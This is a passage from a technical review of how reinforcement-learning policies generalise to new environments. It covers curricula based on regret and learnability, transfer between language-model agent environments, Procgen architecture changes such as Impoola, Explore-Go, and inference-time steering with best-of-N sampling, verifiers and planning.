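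Mehta and colleagues illustrated the idea with a simulated lunar lander whose engine strength ranged from 8 to 20, with weaker engines making the task harder. An agent trained only on strengths from 8 to 11 did better across the whole range than one trained uniformly on all of it. Active randomisation learned a similar emphasis on weak engines. It sampled almost evenly for the first 650,000 steps, concentrated on strong engines until about step 800,000, and then shifted to weak ones. The resulting agent came close to expert performance, while the uniformly trained agent failed with weak engines.

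In a second task, a robot arm pushed a puck whose friction and damping varied. Only a quarter of the training environments let the puck slide, and these were the hardest. Active randomisation sampled them more often. The test regions lay outside the training range, and active randomisation outperformed uniform sampling in all but one of them. Policies trained with uniform sampling also sometimes lost skills they had gained earlier.

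The method uses unusual behaviour as a proxy for poor behaviour, which is a weakness because the two can differ. A good policy should push harder on carpet than on ice. If ice were the reference environment, the discriminator could easily recognise carpet episodes, and the sampler would keep proposing carpet even after the policy had mastered it.

### Regret and learnability

Researchers who study curricula usually call a context a *level* and the component that chooses levels a *teacher*. In *unsupervised environment design*, a general framework for curriculum methods, the teacher selects levels that maximise some score while the agent maximises its return. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) describes domain randomisation as the special case in which every level has the same score, so the teacher picks at random.

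A teacher that picked the levels with the lowest return would often pick impossible ones. Many methods therefore use *regret*, the difference between the best return any policy could achieve on a level and the return of the current policy:

$$\text{Regret}(\pi, c) = J(\pi^*_c, c) - J(\pi, c)$$

Here $\pi^*_c$ is the best policy for level $c$. Suppose the best possible return on a FrozenLake map is 0.9. An agent that finds the best route in half its attempts and falls into a hole in the rest averages 0.45, so its regret is 0.9 − 0.45 = 0.45.

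*Learnability* is a simpler score for tasks that end in success or failure. If the agent solves a level with probability $p$, its learnability is $p(1-p)$. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, interpret $p$ as the chance of a positive learning experience and $1-p$ as the room for improvement. The two scores agree on some maps and differ sharply on others:

| Map | Best return | Agent's return | Success rate | Regret | Learnability |
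|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mastered | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| half learned | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| solvable, but the agent never succeeds | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Regret is highest on the map the agent never solves, because that map has the most room for improvement. But the agent may learn nothing from it, since every attempt earns zero reward. Learnability is highest on the map the agent solves about half the time.

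Regret can also stay high when the agent has nothing left to learn. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Monette, Letcher and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a level whose returns run from 0 to 1, but where the agent's limited observations keep it from exceeding 0.7, so its regret can never fall below 0.3. Similarly, a policy that can't see whether it is on ice or carpet always has a regret of at least 1 on one of them, so a teacher that maximises regret would keep presenting those surfaces without any benefit.

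### Algorithms that choose levels

In *adversarial generation*, the teacher is a learning agent that builds levels. PAIRED (Dennis et al., 2020) trains a second player, the *antagonist*, alongside the original agent, the *student*. Both play each level, and the teacher's reward is the antagonist's return minus the student's. This difference approximates regret, because computing true regret would require the best policy for every level. The teacher gets no reward for an impossible level, because both players fail.

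The ideal outcome of this competition is

$$\min_{\pi} \max_{c} \; \text{Regret}(\pi, c)$$

a policy whose largest regret on any level is as small as possible. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, explain the attraction. If teacher and student reach an equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing its strategy alone, and the rewards meet certain conditions, the student must be able to solve every solvable level.

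*Prioritised level replay* (PLR) chooses training levels without a learned teacher. It draws random levels, runs the agent on them, and stores those with the highest scores. It then trains the agent on stored levels, choosing them by score and by how long ago the agent last played them. A later method, ACCEL, also makes small random changes to stored levels, so it can build on difficult levels it has already found.

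PLR and ACCEL usually estimate regret from the agent's own results. One estimate, MaxMC, takes the highest return the agent has achieved on a level and subtracts the return its value network predicts, averaged over the steps of an episode. This estimate can be too low or too high. On the map the agent never solves, the highest return so far is 0, so the estimate is about 0 even though the true regret is 0.8. On the mastered map, if the value network predicts 0.5 when the agent actually gets 0.9, the estimate is 0.4 even though the true regret is 0.

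Rutherford and colleagues found that such errors matter in practice. They took an agent trained with PLR in a simulated robot navigation task, collected 2,500 levels that ranged from unsolved to mastered, and compared the levels' scores with the agent's success rates. MaxMC did not correlate with learnability and correlated only slightly with success. Another common estimate, positive value loss, was only weakly related to learnability and often gave high scores to levels the agent had already mastered. The agent therefore spent much of its training on levels from which it could learn little. The problem was in the estimates, because regret worked well when they could compute it exactly.

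*Sampling for Learnability* runs the current policy on random levels (5,000 by default) and keeps the 1,000 with the highest $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the policy's success rate on a level. It then trains the policy on a mixture of those levels and new random ones, and repeats the search after 50 updates.

### Do curricula beat uniform sampling?

The evidence for curricula is mixed. In the multi-robot version of the navigation task, Rutherford and colleagues found that the leading regret-based methods did not beat domain randomisation. Another curriculum method, Sampling for Learnability, beat both in all four domains the researchers tested.

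Their evaluation was also stricter than usual. They sampled 10,000 solvable levels instead of using a few hand-designed ones, identified those where each agent did worst, and ran the agent on them again before reporting its success rate. They repeated the run because some levels would be in the worst group only through bad luck.

Mead and colleagues then added a key and a locked door to a standard maze task. In most random mazes, the agent can ignore both, but in a small share the door blocks the only route and the agent must fetch the key first. All the test mazes required the key. Sampling for Learnability performed poorly, and PLR with the older regret estimates did extremely poorly. Mead and colleagues suggest that a score based only on the final outcome misses useful information about what happened during the episode.

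Their alternative, *maximised negative advantage*, scores a level by the moments when an episode goes worse than the value network predicted. Levels the agent has never solved score zero, to avoid rewarding impossible ones. PLR did much better with this score. A new generator did better still. It builds each part of the maze only when the student is about to see it, so the teacher gets feedback throughout the episode. Its advantage over PLR grew as the mazes increased from 13×13 to 21×21, probably because useful large mazes are very hard to find by random sampling.

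Training took about four times as long as with PLR or ACCEL. The main comparison gave each method the same number of student updates, not the same computation, so it favours the slower method. Mead and colleagues acknowledge that replay may be preferable for small environments. An older kind of generator, which builds the whole maze in advance, did worse on the ordinary mazes than every other method, including uniform sampling, so a learned adversary does not guarantee a better curriculum.

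Monette and colleagues point out that PAIRED's theoretical guarantee holds only if training reaches an equilibrium, which is unlikely when both players are neural networks. They developed a method that provably converges. It assigns probabilities to a fixed set of levels, raises them for high-scoring levels, and adds a term that keeps the teacher from concentrating on just one. The proof guarantees only a locally optimal policy, which is much weaker than guaranteeing that the policy solves every solvable level. The method beat earlier ones in two of three environments, but Monette and colleagues relaxed some of the proof's assumptions in those experiments because doing so improved performance.

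Researchers also disagree about whether to train on random levels as well as selected ones. One version of PLR generalises better when it scores random levels but does not train on them, a finding that *TRACED* (2025) calls unintuitive. Monette and colleagues, however, observe that methods of this kind tend to work best when the agent also trains on some unselected levels. The answer may depend on how good the scores are, since training on random levels gives some protection against misleading scores.

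Monette and colleagues also note that uniform sampling can compete with curricula in simple environments but does worse in complex ones, which fits the maze results. Uniform sampling is a sensible starting point when most random levels are useful, but a curriculum is more promising when the important levels are rare, provided its score can be used to identify them.

Goal misgeneralisation is one reason to care about rare levels. The agent that heads for anything red when it should reach a red cross may encounter another red object in only one training level in a thousand. Correcting the mistake would then raise average return by at most a thousandth of the reward, so domain randomisation provides very little training signal to correct it. The agent's regret on that one level is large, however, and *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses PLR and ACCEL to train on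 such high-regret levels. PLR can only replay levels that the random generator has already produced, so the generator must sometimes produce a level that separates the two goals.

### Language-model agents in unfamiliar environments

A new environment can change a language model agent's task, observation format and available actions all at once. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested how far training carries over to new environments. They trained the 3-billion-weight and 7-billion-weight versions of the open model Qwen2.5 in one environment at a time. The five environments covered online shopping (WebShop), answering questions with a search engine (SearchQA), household tasks (AlfWorld), crafting items in a game (TextCraft) and a grid world (BabyAI).

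Training in one environment raised scores there by an average of about 51 points for the smaller model and 41 for the larger, but raised scores in the other four environments by only 3.32 and 3.44 points. Xi and colleagues tested 20 transfers with the larger model, of which 15 raised the score and 5 lowered it. Training this model on SearchQA raised its WebShop score from 28.59 to 47.07, apparently because it learned to write better search queries. Its WebShop score fell to 10.25 after training on BabyAI, which lists the available actions at every step. Xi and colleagues think the agent came to depend on that list.

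Curricula helped somewhat within a single environment. In 7 of 10 comparisons, training on easy tasks and then hard ones gave a higher overall score than mixing them, though usually by only a few points. The order of environments mattered too. Agents that trained on BabyAI and then SearchQA scored 15.63 points higher on TextCraft than agents that trained in the reverse order. When Xi and colleagues trained a model on all five environments in sequence, it did about as well as one trained on a mixture of them. A developer who can obtain or build something close to the target environment should therefore include it in training rather than rely on transfer.

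In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) considered what to do when the target environment is unknown. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model separately on each of four environments: WebShop, ALFWorld (a household simulation), SciWorld (a simulated science laboratory) and Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle). Training usually reduced performance in the other environments, but the reduction tended to be smaller when the training environment had long observations and required long plans. Realism seemed to matter less, since training on the abstract Sokoban puzzle preserved other skills better than training on ALFWorld did. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that four environments provide only weak evidence for these patterns.

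They then tested one of these factors directly by adding irrelevant text to the observations in about half of the training episodes. In a household task, for instance, the text might mention a monitor showing a shopping page. The task, actions and rewards stayed the same. For models that had first learned from example episodes, the average success rates in the other three environments were:

| Training environment | Before reinforcement learning | After ordinary training | After training with irrelevant text |
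|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 23.5% | 16.8% | 17.9% |
| WebShop | 18.0% | 13.3% | 17.7% |
| Sokoban | 26.1% | 22.3% | 23.6% |

Adding irrelevant text improved these results by 7.0%, 33.4% and 5.7% relative to ordinary training. It recovered nearly all of the average loss after WebShop training but only about a sixth after ALFWorld training. In eight of the nine individual comparisons, the model still did worse than before reinforcement learning. The technique requires few extra resources and had little effect on performance in the training environment, although the gain on ALFWorld fell from 60.6 to 56.6 points.

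Liu and colleagues conclude that richer observations cause better generalisation, but their experiment supports a narrower claim because the text they added was also random and irrelevant. The models may have benefited from learning to ignore distractions, much as visual randomisation is supposed to teach a robot to ignore wall colour. Adding useful information of the same length would help separate the two explanations.

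The two studies differ on whether training in one environment helps or harms performance elsewhere. This may be because the Llama model had already been trained on three of the four environments before reinforcement learning began, so its performance in them could fall further. The studies also used different models and environments.

Keeping the interface the same across tasks may make transfer easier. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs*, trained models on general reading tasks inside a virtual computer, where they could run commands and edit files. They report that models using the same basic tools improved in areas from mathematics to software engineering. A model that has learned to search files and run programs can use those skills on many subjects, whereas an agent that depends on BabyAI's list of actions will struggle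 when that list is unavailable.

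## Retraining with a different network or learning algorithm

A developer who can't obtain more varied environments can still change what the policy learns from the ones available. This section covers four intrinsic methods: a different network, regularisation and image augmentation, separate networks for the policy and the value estimate, and wider exploration during training. Much of the evidence comes from Procgen, OpenAI's set of arcade-style games.

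### The Procgen protocol

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, a set of 16 games. In each, the policy receives a 64×64-pixel colour image and chooses one of 15 actions. Levels differ in layout, graphics, and where and when enemies appear.

The protocol described earlier, with 200 training levels and 25 million steps, is Procgen's easy setting. The hard setting uses 500 levels and 200 million steps, though later studies often stop at 100 million or fewer. Both settings test the policy on the full range of levels, of which the training levels are a negligible fraction. An easy run took Cobbe and colleagues about 3 hours on a GPU and a hard run about 24 hours, which helps explain why so many results come from the easy setting.

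Because the games award points on different scales, researchers convert each average return $R$ to a normalised score:

$$R_{\text{norm}} = \frac{R - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}$$

Each game has its own constants $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$. A score of 0 roughly corresponds to random play and 1 to the best possible play.

Two hundred training levels is very few. When Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels, the agents needed as many as 10,000 to close the generalisation gap. In another experiment, agents that always met the levels in the same order became competent at the first several, but a random order revealed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

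### Telling better generalisation from better optimisation

A new network or algorithm can raise the test score simply because it learns the task better everywhere, including on the training levels. That is better optimisation, and it is useful, but it doesn't solve the problem of a policy that fails only in new contexts. Suppose the original policy scores 0.80 on training levels and 0.50 on test levels, a gap of 0.30. Retraining could change the scores in several ways:

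| Training score | Test score | Gap | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 | better optimisation |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | better generalisation |
| 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.15 | better generalisation, at some cost on the training levels |
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 | better fitting of the training levels only |

This comparison becomes unreliable when training scores are already close to the maximum. They can't rise much further, so almost any improvement will appear mainly in the test score and narrow the gap.

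A second check is to train both versions on the full range of levels, as Procgen's separate protocol for *sample efficiency* (how much an agent learns from a given amount of experience) requires. Neither version can then overfit a small training set, so if the new one still does better, at least part of its advantage comes from learning the task better.

### Wider and restructured networks

The usual Procgen network, IMPALA, is a convolutional network, whose layers slide small filters across the image to detect patterns. Its *width* is the number of filters in each layer. Cobbe and colleagues tried one, two and four times the standard width. The wider networks did better on unseen levels, but they also did better when agents trained on the full range of levels, so better optimisation probably accounts for part of the gain.

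Making a network bigger doesn't always help. *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how hard it is to add parameters in reinforcement learning without losing performance. *Module-Specific Training Strategies for Effective Network Scaling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared encoders, the parts of a network that process its input, at sizes from 2 million to 154 million parameters. In two tasks where simulated bodies had to run, whether extra size helped depended most on the design of the network.

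IMPALA has one large, inefficient layer. At double width, its filters reduce a 64×64 image to an 8×8 grid with 64 numbers in each cell. The network then *flattens* this grid into a list of 4,096 numbers and connects each one to 256 units. These connections hold about 73% of the network's 1.44 million weights. Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues (2025), in *Impoola*, found the problem when a programming mistake removed most of this layer's weights and the agent still performed well.

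The replacement, Impoola, averages each of the 64 features over the whole grid (*global average pooling*), leaving 64 numbers instead of 4,096. The same network then has only 0.41 million weights. Averaging also makes the network less sensitive to position. If a feature responds to an enemy, its average is much the same whether the enemy is on the left or the right, so what the policy learns about enemies in one place is easier to apply elsewhere.

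The largest Impoola network scored 17% higher on unseen levels than the largest IMPALA network, with 35% fewer parameters. At double width on the easy setting, the two networks had similar training scores but Impoola had clearly higher test scores, which suggests that it generalises better. Impoola also seems to learn the games better, because it had higher training scores on the hard setting and kept an advantage when agents trained on the full range of levels.

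Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues (2026), in *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization*, then gave both networks sharper images of the same scenes. IMPALA's best test score was 0.527, at 80×80 pixels. Impoola's best was 28% higher, at 0.674, with 112×112 pixels. One likely reason is that IMPALA's flattened grid grows with the image. With double-width networks and 112×112 images, IMPALA would have about 3.2 million connections from this grid, while Impoola's count would stay at about 16,000.

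As resolution rose from 48×48 to 112×112, the widest Impoola network's gap fell from about 0.30 to 0.23. Training scores were already around 0.9, so the smaller gap could partly reflect their limited room to rise. Higher resolution also helped when networks were trained on the full range of levels, but less. The gains therefore seem to come both from clearer images of the game and from better generalisation from few levels. Training took about 2.7 times as long at 112×112 as at the standard resolution.

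Jesson and Jiang (2024), in *Improving Generalization on the ProcGen Benchmark with Simple Architectural Changes and Scale*, gave the policy several recent images instead of one, because a single image may not show which way an object is moving. Their network slides its filters along the sequence of images as well as across each image, so it can learn to detect a movement whenever it occurs. They applied these changes to VSOP, a learning algorithm from *ReLU to the Rescue* (2023) that emphasises exploration more than PPO does.

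The first version used 8 images, and the second used 16 and doubled the network's width. In the second version, the average test score over the middle half of the results rose from 0.43 to 0.70. The "optimality gap" fell from 0.58 to 0.36, but this measures the distance from a perfect test score, not the difference between training and test scores. Jesson and Jiang report only test scores, so better optimisation could explain much of the improvement.

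With PPO, the extra images and new filters didn't bring the same gain and worsened performance in some games. Jesson and Jiang suspect that PPO doesn't collect informative enough experience to benefit from larger networks. Their experiment can't establish this, because the PPO version kept the standard width. Cobbe and colleagues and Trumpp and colleagues found that PPO can benefit from wider networks. But Cobbe and colleagues also found that giving PPO several images made little difference, so PPO may be failing to exploit the extra images.

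### Regularisation, image augmentation and random layers

*Regularisation* makes it harder for a network to fit accidental details of its training data. One form, weight decay, penalises large weights. Another, *dropout*, sets some of the network's internal values to zero at random during training, so that the network can't depend too heavily on any one value. VSOP uses a dropout rate of 7.5%, but mainly for exploration. Each random choice of values to remove gives a slightly different policy, so the agent tries different actions, especially where it is unsure. VSOP outperformed PPO on Procgen, but the two differ in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much dropout contributed.

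*Image augmentation* alters the images from which the policy learns, for example by cropping them randomly or changing their colours, without changing the correct behaviour. Like the penalty that Slaoui and colleagues used for colour, it suits only changes that the developer knows are harmless. Mirroring a FrozenLake map swaps left and right, so the correct action must change too, and recolouring objects would be a mistake if the agent's goal were a red cross among crosses of other colours.

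A *randomised layer* is a less specific form of augmentation. It passes each image through filters with random weights before the image reaches the rest of the network, and draws new weights repeatedly during training. Colours and textures keep changing while shapes mostly survive, which encourages the policy to rely on shapes. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that even random filters and crops inconsistent with the real data can improve generalisation.

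In their own experiments, they trained simulated robots from camera images in only 30 starting configurations, using RAD, an algorithm that crops images at random. On a task where the robot turns an object with a finger, changing how the agent explored significantly improved its results on new configurations, so random cropping had evidently not removed everything that limited generalisation.

### Separate networks for policy and value

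PPO trains a *value function* alongside the policy to predict the return from the present situation. It uses this prediction to determine whether an action turned out better or worse than expected. The policy and value function usually share an encoder to save computation. Sharing can cause overfitting because predicting the return sometimes requires information that choosing an action doesn't.

Suppose an agent must run right to reach a coin worth 1. Two training levels look the same near the start except for their backgrounds, but the coin is 50 steps away in the blue level and 500 steps away in the green one. With a typical Procgen discount factor of 0.999, the correct values are $0.999^{50} \approx 0.95$ and $0.999^{500} \approx 0.61$. The best action is the same in both levels, but the value function can predict the difference in value only by using the background. With just 200 training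 levels, memorising such details can greatly reduce its error. If the policy shares an encoder with the value function, it also receives these details, and it may associate them with particular actions and behave badly when a new level has an unfamiliar background.

With separate encoders, the value function can still memorise backgrounds, but the policy doesn't share the features it learns. Deployment uses only the policy, so a value function that fails on new levels does no harm. The second encoder requires extra computation during training, and the policy may also lose useful features that its encoder would have learned from predicting the return. Raileanu and Fergus proposed this kind of separation in 2021, and their method, DAAC, was still a baseline in *A Dual-Agent Adversarial Framework for Robust Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

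Trumpp and colleagues found a related difference between the policy and the value function in their study of image resolution. They measured how strongly each pixel influenced the outputs in Starpilot, a game with small, fast projectiles. As resolution rose from 64×64 to 112×112, the share of pixels with little influence on Impoola's policy grew from about 0.72 to 0.82, and the remaining influence was concentrated on the player's ship, enemies and projectiles. The value function still responded to large parts of the scene. This fits the argument for separate encoders but doesn't test it, because the two functions shared an encoder throughout.

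### Explore-Go and the value of irrelevant states

An agent that has found the best route in a single fixed environment does not need to learn what to do off that route. Jiang and colleagues argued in 2023 that it does need to learn this when it must cope with new contexts. Weltevrede and colleagues use a small cross-shaped grid to explain why.

In one experiment, the agent starts at the end of one of four arms and has to reach the goal at the centre. Each of the four training contexts has its own starting arm and background colour. The best route on each background goes in only one direction, so the agent can earn full reward in training by learning a rule such as "on blue, go down". PPO learned all four training contexts but couldn't reliably reach the goal on a white background. The policy and value function had separate networks, so separating them isn't enough for generalisation when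 the background predicts the action.

The agent can also move directly from the end of one arm to the next. If it explores before heading for the goal, it experiences every arm on every background, and colour no longer predicts the right direction. The extra states are irrelevant to the best route in each training context, but they act like augmented images because they show the same situation in four colours. The developer doesn't need to know in advance that colour is irrelevant.

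This also works for contexts the agent could never have entered during training, which Weltevrede and colleagues call *unreachable*. For example, an agent in a blue grid cannot turn the grid white by moving around. The agent has to generalise to unreachable states because it cannot memorise what to do in them, as it could for every reachable state.

More exploration has a drawback, however. Many algorithms learn the value $Q(s,a)$ of taking action $a$ in state $s$ from a target that is itself partly an estimate:

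$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

Here $r$ is the reward and $s'$ the next state. Suppose $s'$ is next to the goal, where the best action has a value of 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the correct target for the step into $s'$ is 0.99. If the agent reached $s'$ but never tried stepping onto the goal from there, the network might estimate that action's value at only 0.3, which gives a target of about 0.3. The agent would then learn that a good move is bad. The network may have to rely on new accidental details to fit such errors.

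Weltevrede and colleagues observed both effects in Four Rooms, a grid world of rooms connected by narrow doorways. They added random moves to the stored experience of DQN, an algorithm that learns values in this way. Performance in the training contexts barely changed and test performance improved slightly, but the value estimates became less accurate.

Their method, *Explore-Go*, seeks the benefit without the errors. Each training episode proceeds as follows:

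1. The program draws a number $k$ at random between 0 and a maximum $K$.
2. For $k$ steps, a separate exploration policy moves the agent around, ignoring the task's reward.
3. The ordinary agent takes over and treats its current position as the start of the episode.
4. The algorithm trains the agent only on what happens after the takeover.

The agent continues from each unusual position using its own policy, so it learns where its preferred actions lead, and its value estimates improve. Exploration can consist of random actions, but in Four Rooms it followed a novelty bonus. The bonus is $1/\sqrt{N}$ the first time the agent takes an action in a state during an episode and 0 if it repeats that action in that state in the same episode, where $N$ is the number of times it has taken that action in that state in all of training. Testing has no exploration phase.

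Explore-Go also works with PPO, which needs experience from the current policy, because the exploration phase changes only the starting positions for PPO's training. When random actions aren't enough for the exploration phase, PPO needs a second agent, and training that agent takes additional computation.

The gains depended on the benchmark:

| Benchmark | Training and test contexts | Original algorithm | Result with Explore-Go |
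|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-shaped grid | 4 background colours; white in the test | PPO | slower learning, but much better test performance |
| Four Rooms | 200 maps; 200 others with new doorways and goals | DQN and PPO | better test performance with both, but worse training performance with PPO |
| ViZDoom "My Way Home", a first-person maze | 4 goal positions; 14 in the test | a PPO variant with memory | similar training performance, significantly better test performance |
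| Two robot control tasks, using numerical measurements | 5 starting configurations; the full range in the test | SAC | a slight advantage that may be due to chance |
| The same two tasks, using images | 30 starting configurations; the full range in the test | RAD | clearly better on the finger task, less clear on the reaching task |

The comparisons count the exploration steps, so Explore-Go did better despite training on less experience. With PPO in Four Rooms, the training score fell while the test score rose, so better optimisation alone can't explain the result. Weltevrede and colleagues chose their settings using separate validation contexts before the final test.

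To see whether exploration alone was responsible, Weltevrede and colleagues compared Explore-Go in Four Rooms with a method from Jiang and colleagues that keeps exploring throughout training. That method tried more of the possible states and actions, but its values were less accurate and it generalised worse. Adding experience from the exploration phase to Explore-Go's training data also made its values less accurate and its test performance worse. These results support the explanation about value targets, though Weltevrede and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments don't fully isolate it.

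The length of the exploration phase mattered less. Episodes lasted at most 100 steps, and limiting the phase to a maximum of 25, 50 or 100 steps gave broadly similar results. A phase that is too short produces few new starting positions, and one that is too long leaves little time to learn the task.

Most of these tasks require the agent to reach a particular place or position, so the benefit may not extend to other kinds of task. Exploration also can't break a correlation that holds in every state the agent can reach. In the red-cross mazes described earlier, for example, walking around won't reveal whether the goal is the colour or the shape.

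### Matching the change to the failure

For purely visual changes, such as new backgrounds or lighting, augmentation is the most direct choice if the developer knows which changes are harmless. Randomised layers need less detailed knowledge of those changes but can destroy colour information that the policy needs. Separate networks address a narrower problem, where the policy uses appearance to recognise individual training levels.

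Other changes suit new layouts. Explore-Go has the most direct evidence, from tests with new doorways and goals in Four Rooms and new goal positions in ViZDoom. Average pooling helps when familiar objects appear in unfamiliar places, and higher image resolution helps when objects are hard to make out. Trumpp and colleagues found that higher resolution helped most in games with small or distant objects, such as Dodgeball, Starpilot and Maze. It helped less in Coinrun and Jumper, where movement seems to be harder than perception.

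Changed dynamics are the hardest case for all four methods. Several recent images can help a policy judge speed or direction, and a policy with memory can use longer histories. But in their main argument for exploration, Weltevrede and colleagues assume that the agent can observe whatever affects its movement. If dry and slippery floors look alike, exploring more of a dry floor won't teach the policy how to walk on a slippery one. The policy needs experience of slippery floors, which domain randomisation can provide.

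## Steering a frozen policy by sampling, planning and guidance

*Steering* changes a policy's actions at inference time without changing its weights. It may be enough when the policy can produce the right behaviour but rarely does. A developer can sample several actions and execute the best, use a model of the environment to plan ahead, or influence how the policy generates an action. Most recent evidence comes from robot policies that imitate demonstrations, but sampling and planning work with any policy that can produce varied actions.

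### Choosing the best of several proposals

*Best-of-N* sampling repeats four steps:

1. The policy draws $N$ candidate actions for the current observation.
2. A verifier gives each candidate a score.
3. The agent executes the candidate with the highest score.
4. The agent observes the result, and the process starts again.

In robotics, a candidate is usually a *chunk*, a short sequence of movements, which gives the verifier more to evaluate than a single movement would.

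Suppose each candidate is good with probability $p$, independently of the others, and the verifier always recognises a good one. The method then fails only if all $N$ candidates are bad, which has probability $(1-p)^N$, so

$$P(\text{success}) = 1 - (1-p)^N$$

| Chance that one candidate is good | $N=1$ | $N=5$ | $N=10$ | $N=32$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20% | 67% | 89% | 99.9% |
| 0.05 | 5% | 23% | 40% | 81% |
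| 0.01 | 1% | 5% | 10% | 28% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If each candidate has a probability $p = 0.2$ of being good, five candidates give a 67% chance of at least one good one. At $p = 0.001$, a 90% chance requires about 2,300 candidates, and at $p = 0$ no number is enough.

These figures are for a single decision. If a task requires ten good decisions in a row and the policy gets each one right 80% of the time, it completes the task in about 11% of attempts. With five candidates per decision and a perfect verifier, it would complete 99.7%. If each candidate is good only 20% of the time, the policy would complete 2% of attempts with the same five candidates and verifier. Best-of-N is therefore most valuable in long tasks where the policy is usually right.

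The formula also assumes that $p$ is the same in every context. Suppose it is 0.4 in half of them and 0 in the other half. The average is still 0.2, but sampling five candidates succeeds 46% of the time instead of 67%, and sampling more can never raise the success rate above 50%. A developer who knows only the average success rate will therefore overestimate the benefit of sampling.

### When the verifier is wrong

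Imagine a verifier that approves 90% of good actions but also some bad ones. The robot executes one of the approved candidates at random, or any candidate if the verifier approves none. With $p = 0.2$, the results are:

| Verifier | Success with $N=5$ | Limit as $N$ grows |
|---|---|---|
| perfect | 67% | 100% |
| approves 90% of good actions and 10% of bad ones | 54% | 69% |
| approves 90% of good actions and 30% of bad ones | 40% | 43% |

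Suppose the policy samples a good action with probability $p$, and the verifier approves good actions with probability $a$ and bad ones with probability $b$. As the number of candidates grows, the probability that the chosen action is good approaches $pa/(pa + (1-p)b)$. Beyond some point, improving the verifier therefore helps more than sampling more candidates.

Real verifiers usually score actions rather than approve them. As the policy draws more candidates, it becomes more likely that one is a bad action with a mistakenly high score. The robot executes the highest-scoring candidate, so its success rate can fall as the number of candidates $N$ grows.

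In *Steering Your Generalists*, Nakamoto, Mees and colleagues (2024) designed V-GPS, an early application of best-of-N to general-purpose robot policies. Their verifier is a value function $Q(s, a, l)$ that also takes the robot's instruction $l$. They trained it on recordings of robots at work and labelled the last three steps of each recording as successful. To make the value function less likely to overrate strange proposals, their training algorithm penalises high values for actions unlike those in the recordings. A temperature setting lets the developer choose between always taking the top-scoring action and picking more randomly among good ones.

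The errors Nakamoto and colleagues hoped to fix were mostly small. Octo, an open robot policy, gripped a slippery toy pepper at a bad point, dropped a mushroom before it was over the cloth, and held on to a piece of sushi until its arm had drifted past the pot. Their method, V-GPS, needs no access to a policy's weights. They used the same value function with five policies on 12 tasks, six of them on a real arm. They report an 82% improvement on the real-arm tasks, which seems to be relative to the original success rate rather than in percentage points.

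Developers of competing methods later found smaller benefits. When Li and colleagues tested V-GPS on six real tasks, it raised average success from 0.31 to 0.38. FOREWARN, which predicts the outcome of each proposal and has a vision-language model rank them, reached 0.43, and the group's own VLA-Pilot reached 0.62. They repeated the test on three of the tasks in scenarios that the trained verifiers had not encountered. Average success on those tasks fell from 0.24 to 0.12 with V-GPS and from 0.29 to 0.19 with FOREWARN, but only from 0.55 to 0.50 with VLA-Pilot, whose scoring comes from a general multimodal language model. A learned verifier thus has its own generalisation gap and may fail in the same new conditions as the policy it is supposed to correct.

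*Visual Verification Enables Inference-time Steering and Autonomous Policy Improvement* (Zhang and Shah, 2026) also avoids training a verifier. At the start of a task, a vision-language model draws the path that the robot's gripper should follow as a series of points on the camera image. The policy then proposes five action chunks at each decision. The system projects each chunk's gripper path onto the image, and the robot executes the chunk whose path is closest to the drawn one. This comparison takes less than a millisecond because the vision-language model doesn't have to evaluate every proposal.

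Their method, VERITAS, raised success rates by an average of 12.6% on four simulated tasks and 35% on real robots. These figures are probably percentage points, which papers on steering often write as "per cent". The real-robot trials tested two policies on two tasks each, with 50 attempts per task. In simulation, every verifier that Zhang and Shah designed beat V-GPS on average, even one based on simple hand-written rules. PIVOT, which chose among basic movements instead of a trained policy's proposals, never succeeded on the real tasks.

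Success stopped improving beyond eight candidates, perhaps because some situations offered no good candidate or the verifier made errors. The gains were largest on the hardest task, stacking blocks. Zhang and Shah suggest that the policy's proposals vary more when it is uncertain, which gives the verifier more to choose from. However, the drawn path never changes, so it can become useless if someone moves the target during the task.

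### Planning ahead with a model

Some actions have bad consequences that appear only several steps later. On FrozenLake, a move onto safe ice can lead into a dead end surrounded by holes. A *planner* uses a model of the environment to predict such consequences before the agent moves. It tries sequences of actions in the model, scores the predicted outcomes and executes the first action or chunk of actions from the best sequence. It then plans again from the new observation, so it can correct some earlier errors.

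When the policy generates the sequences, planning is a form of best-of-N with a verifier that has more information. A planner can also generate its own sequences, which makes it useful even when the policy never produces the right action. On an 8×8 FrozenLake map with known holes, an exhaustive search finds a safe route if one exists, regardless of the policy's action probabilities.

In 2020, Hamrick and colleagues studied planning in MuZero, which learns a model of its environment and searches with it, on Atari games, control tasks and 9×9 Go. Planning helped most during training, where it produced better experience and better targets for the policy. Simple, shallow searches usually worked as well as complex ones. Planning alone was not enough for strong generalisation, probably because the planner relied on a learned model and learned value estimates, which, like the policy, can be wrong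 in new conditions.

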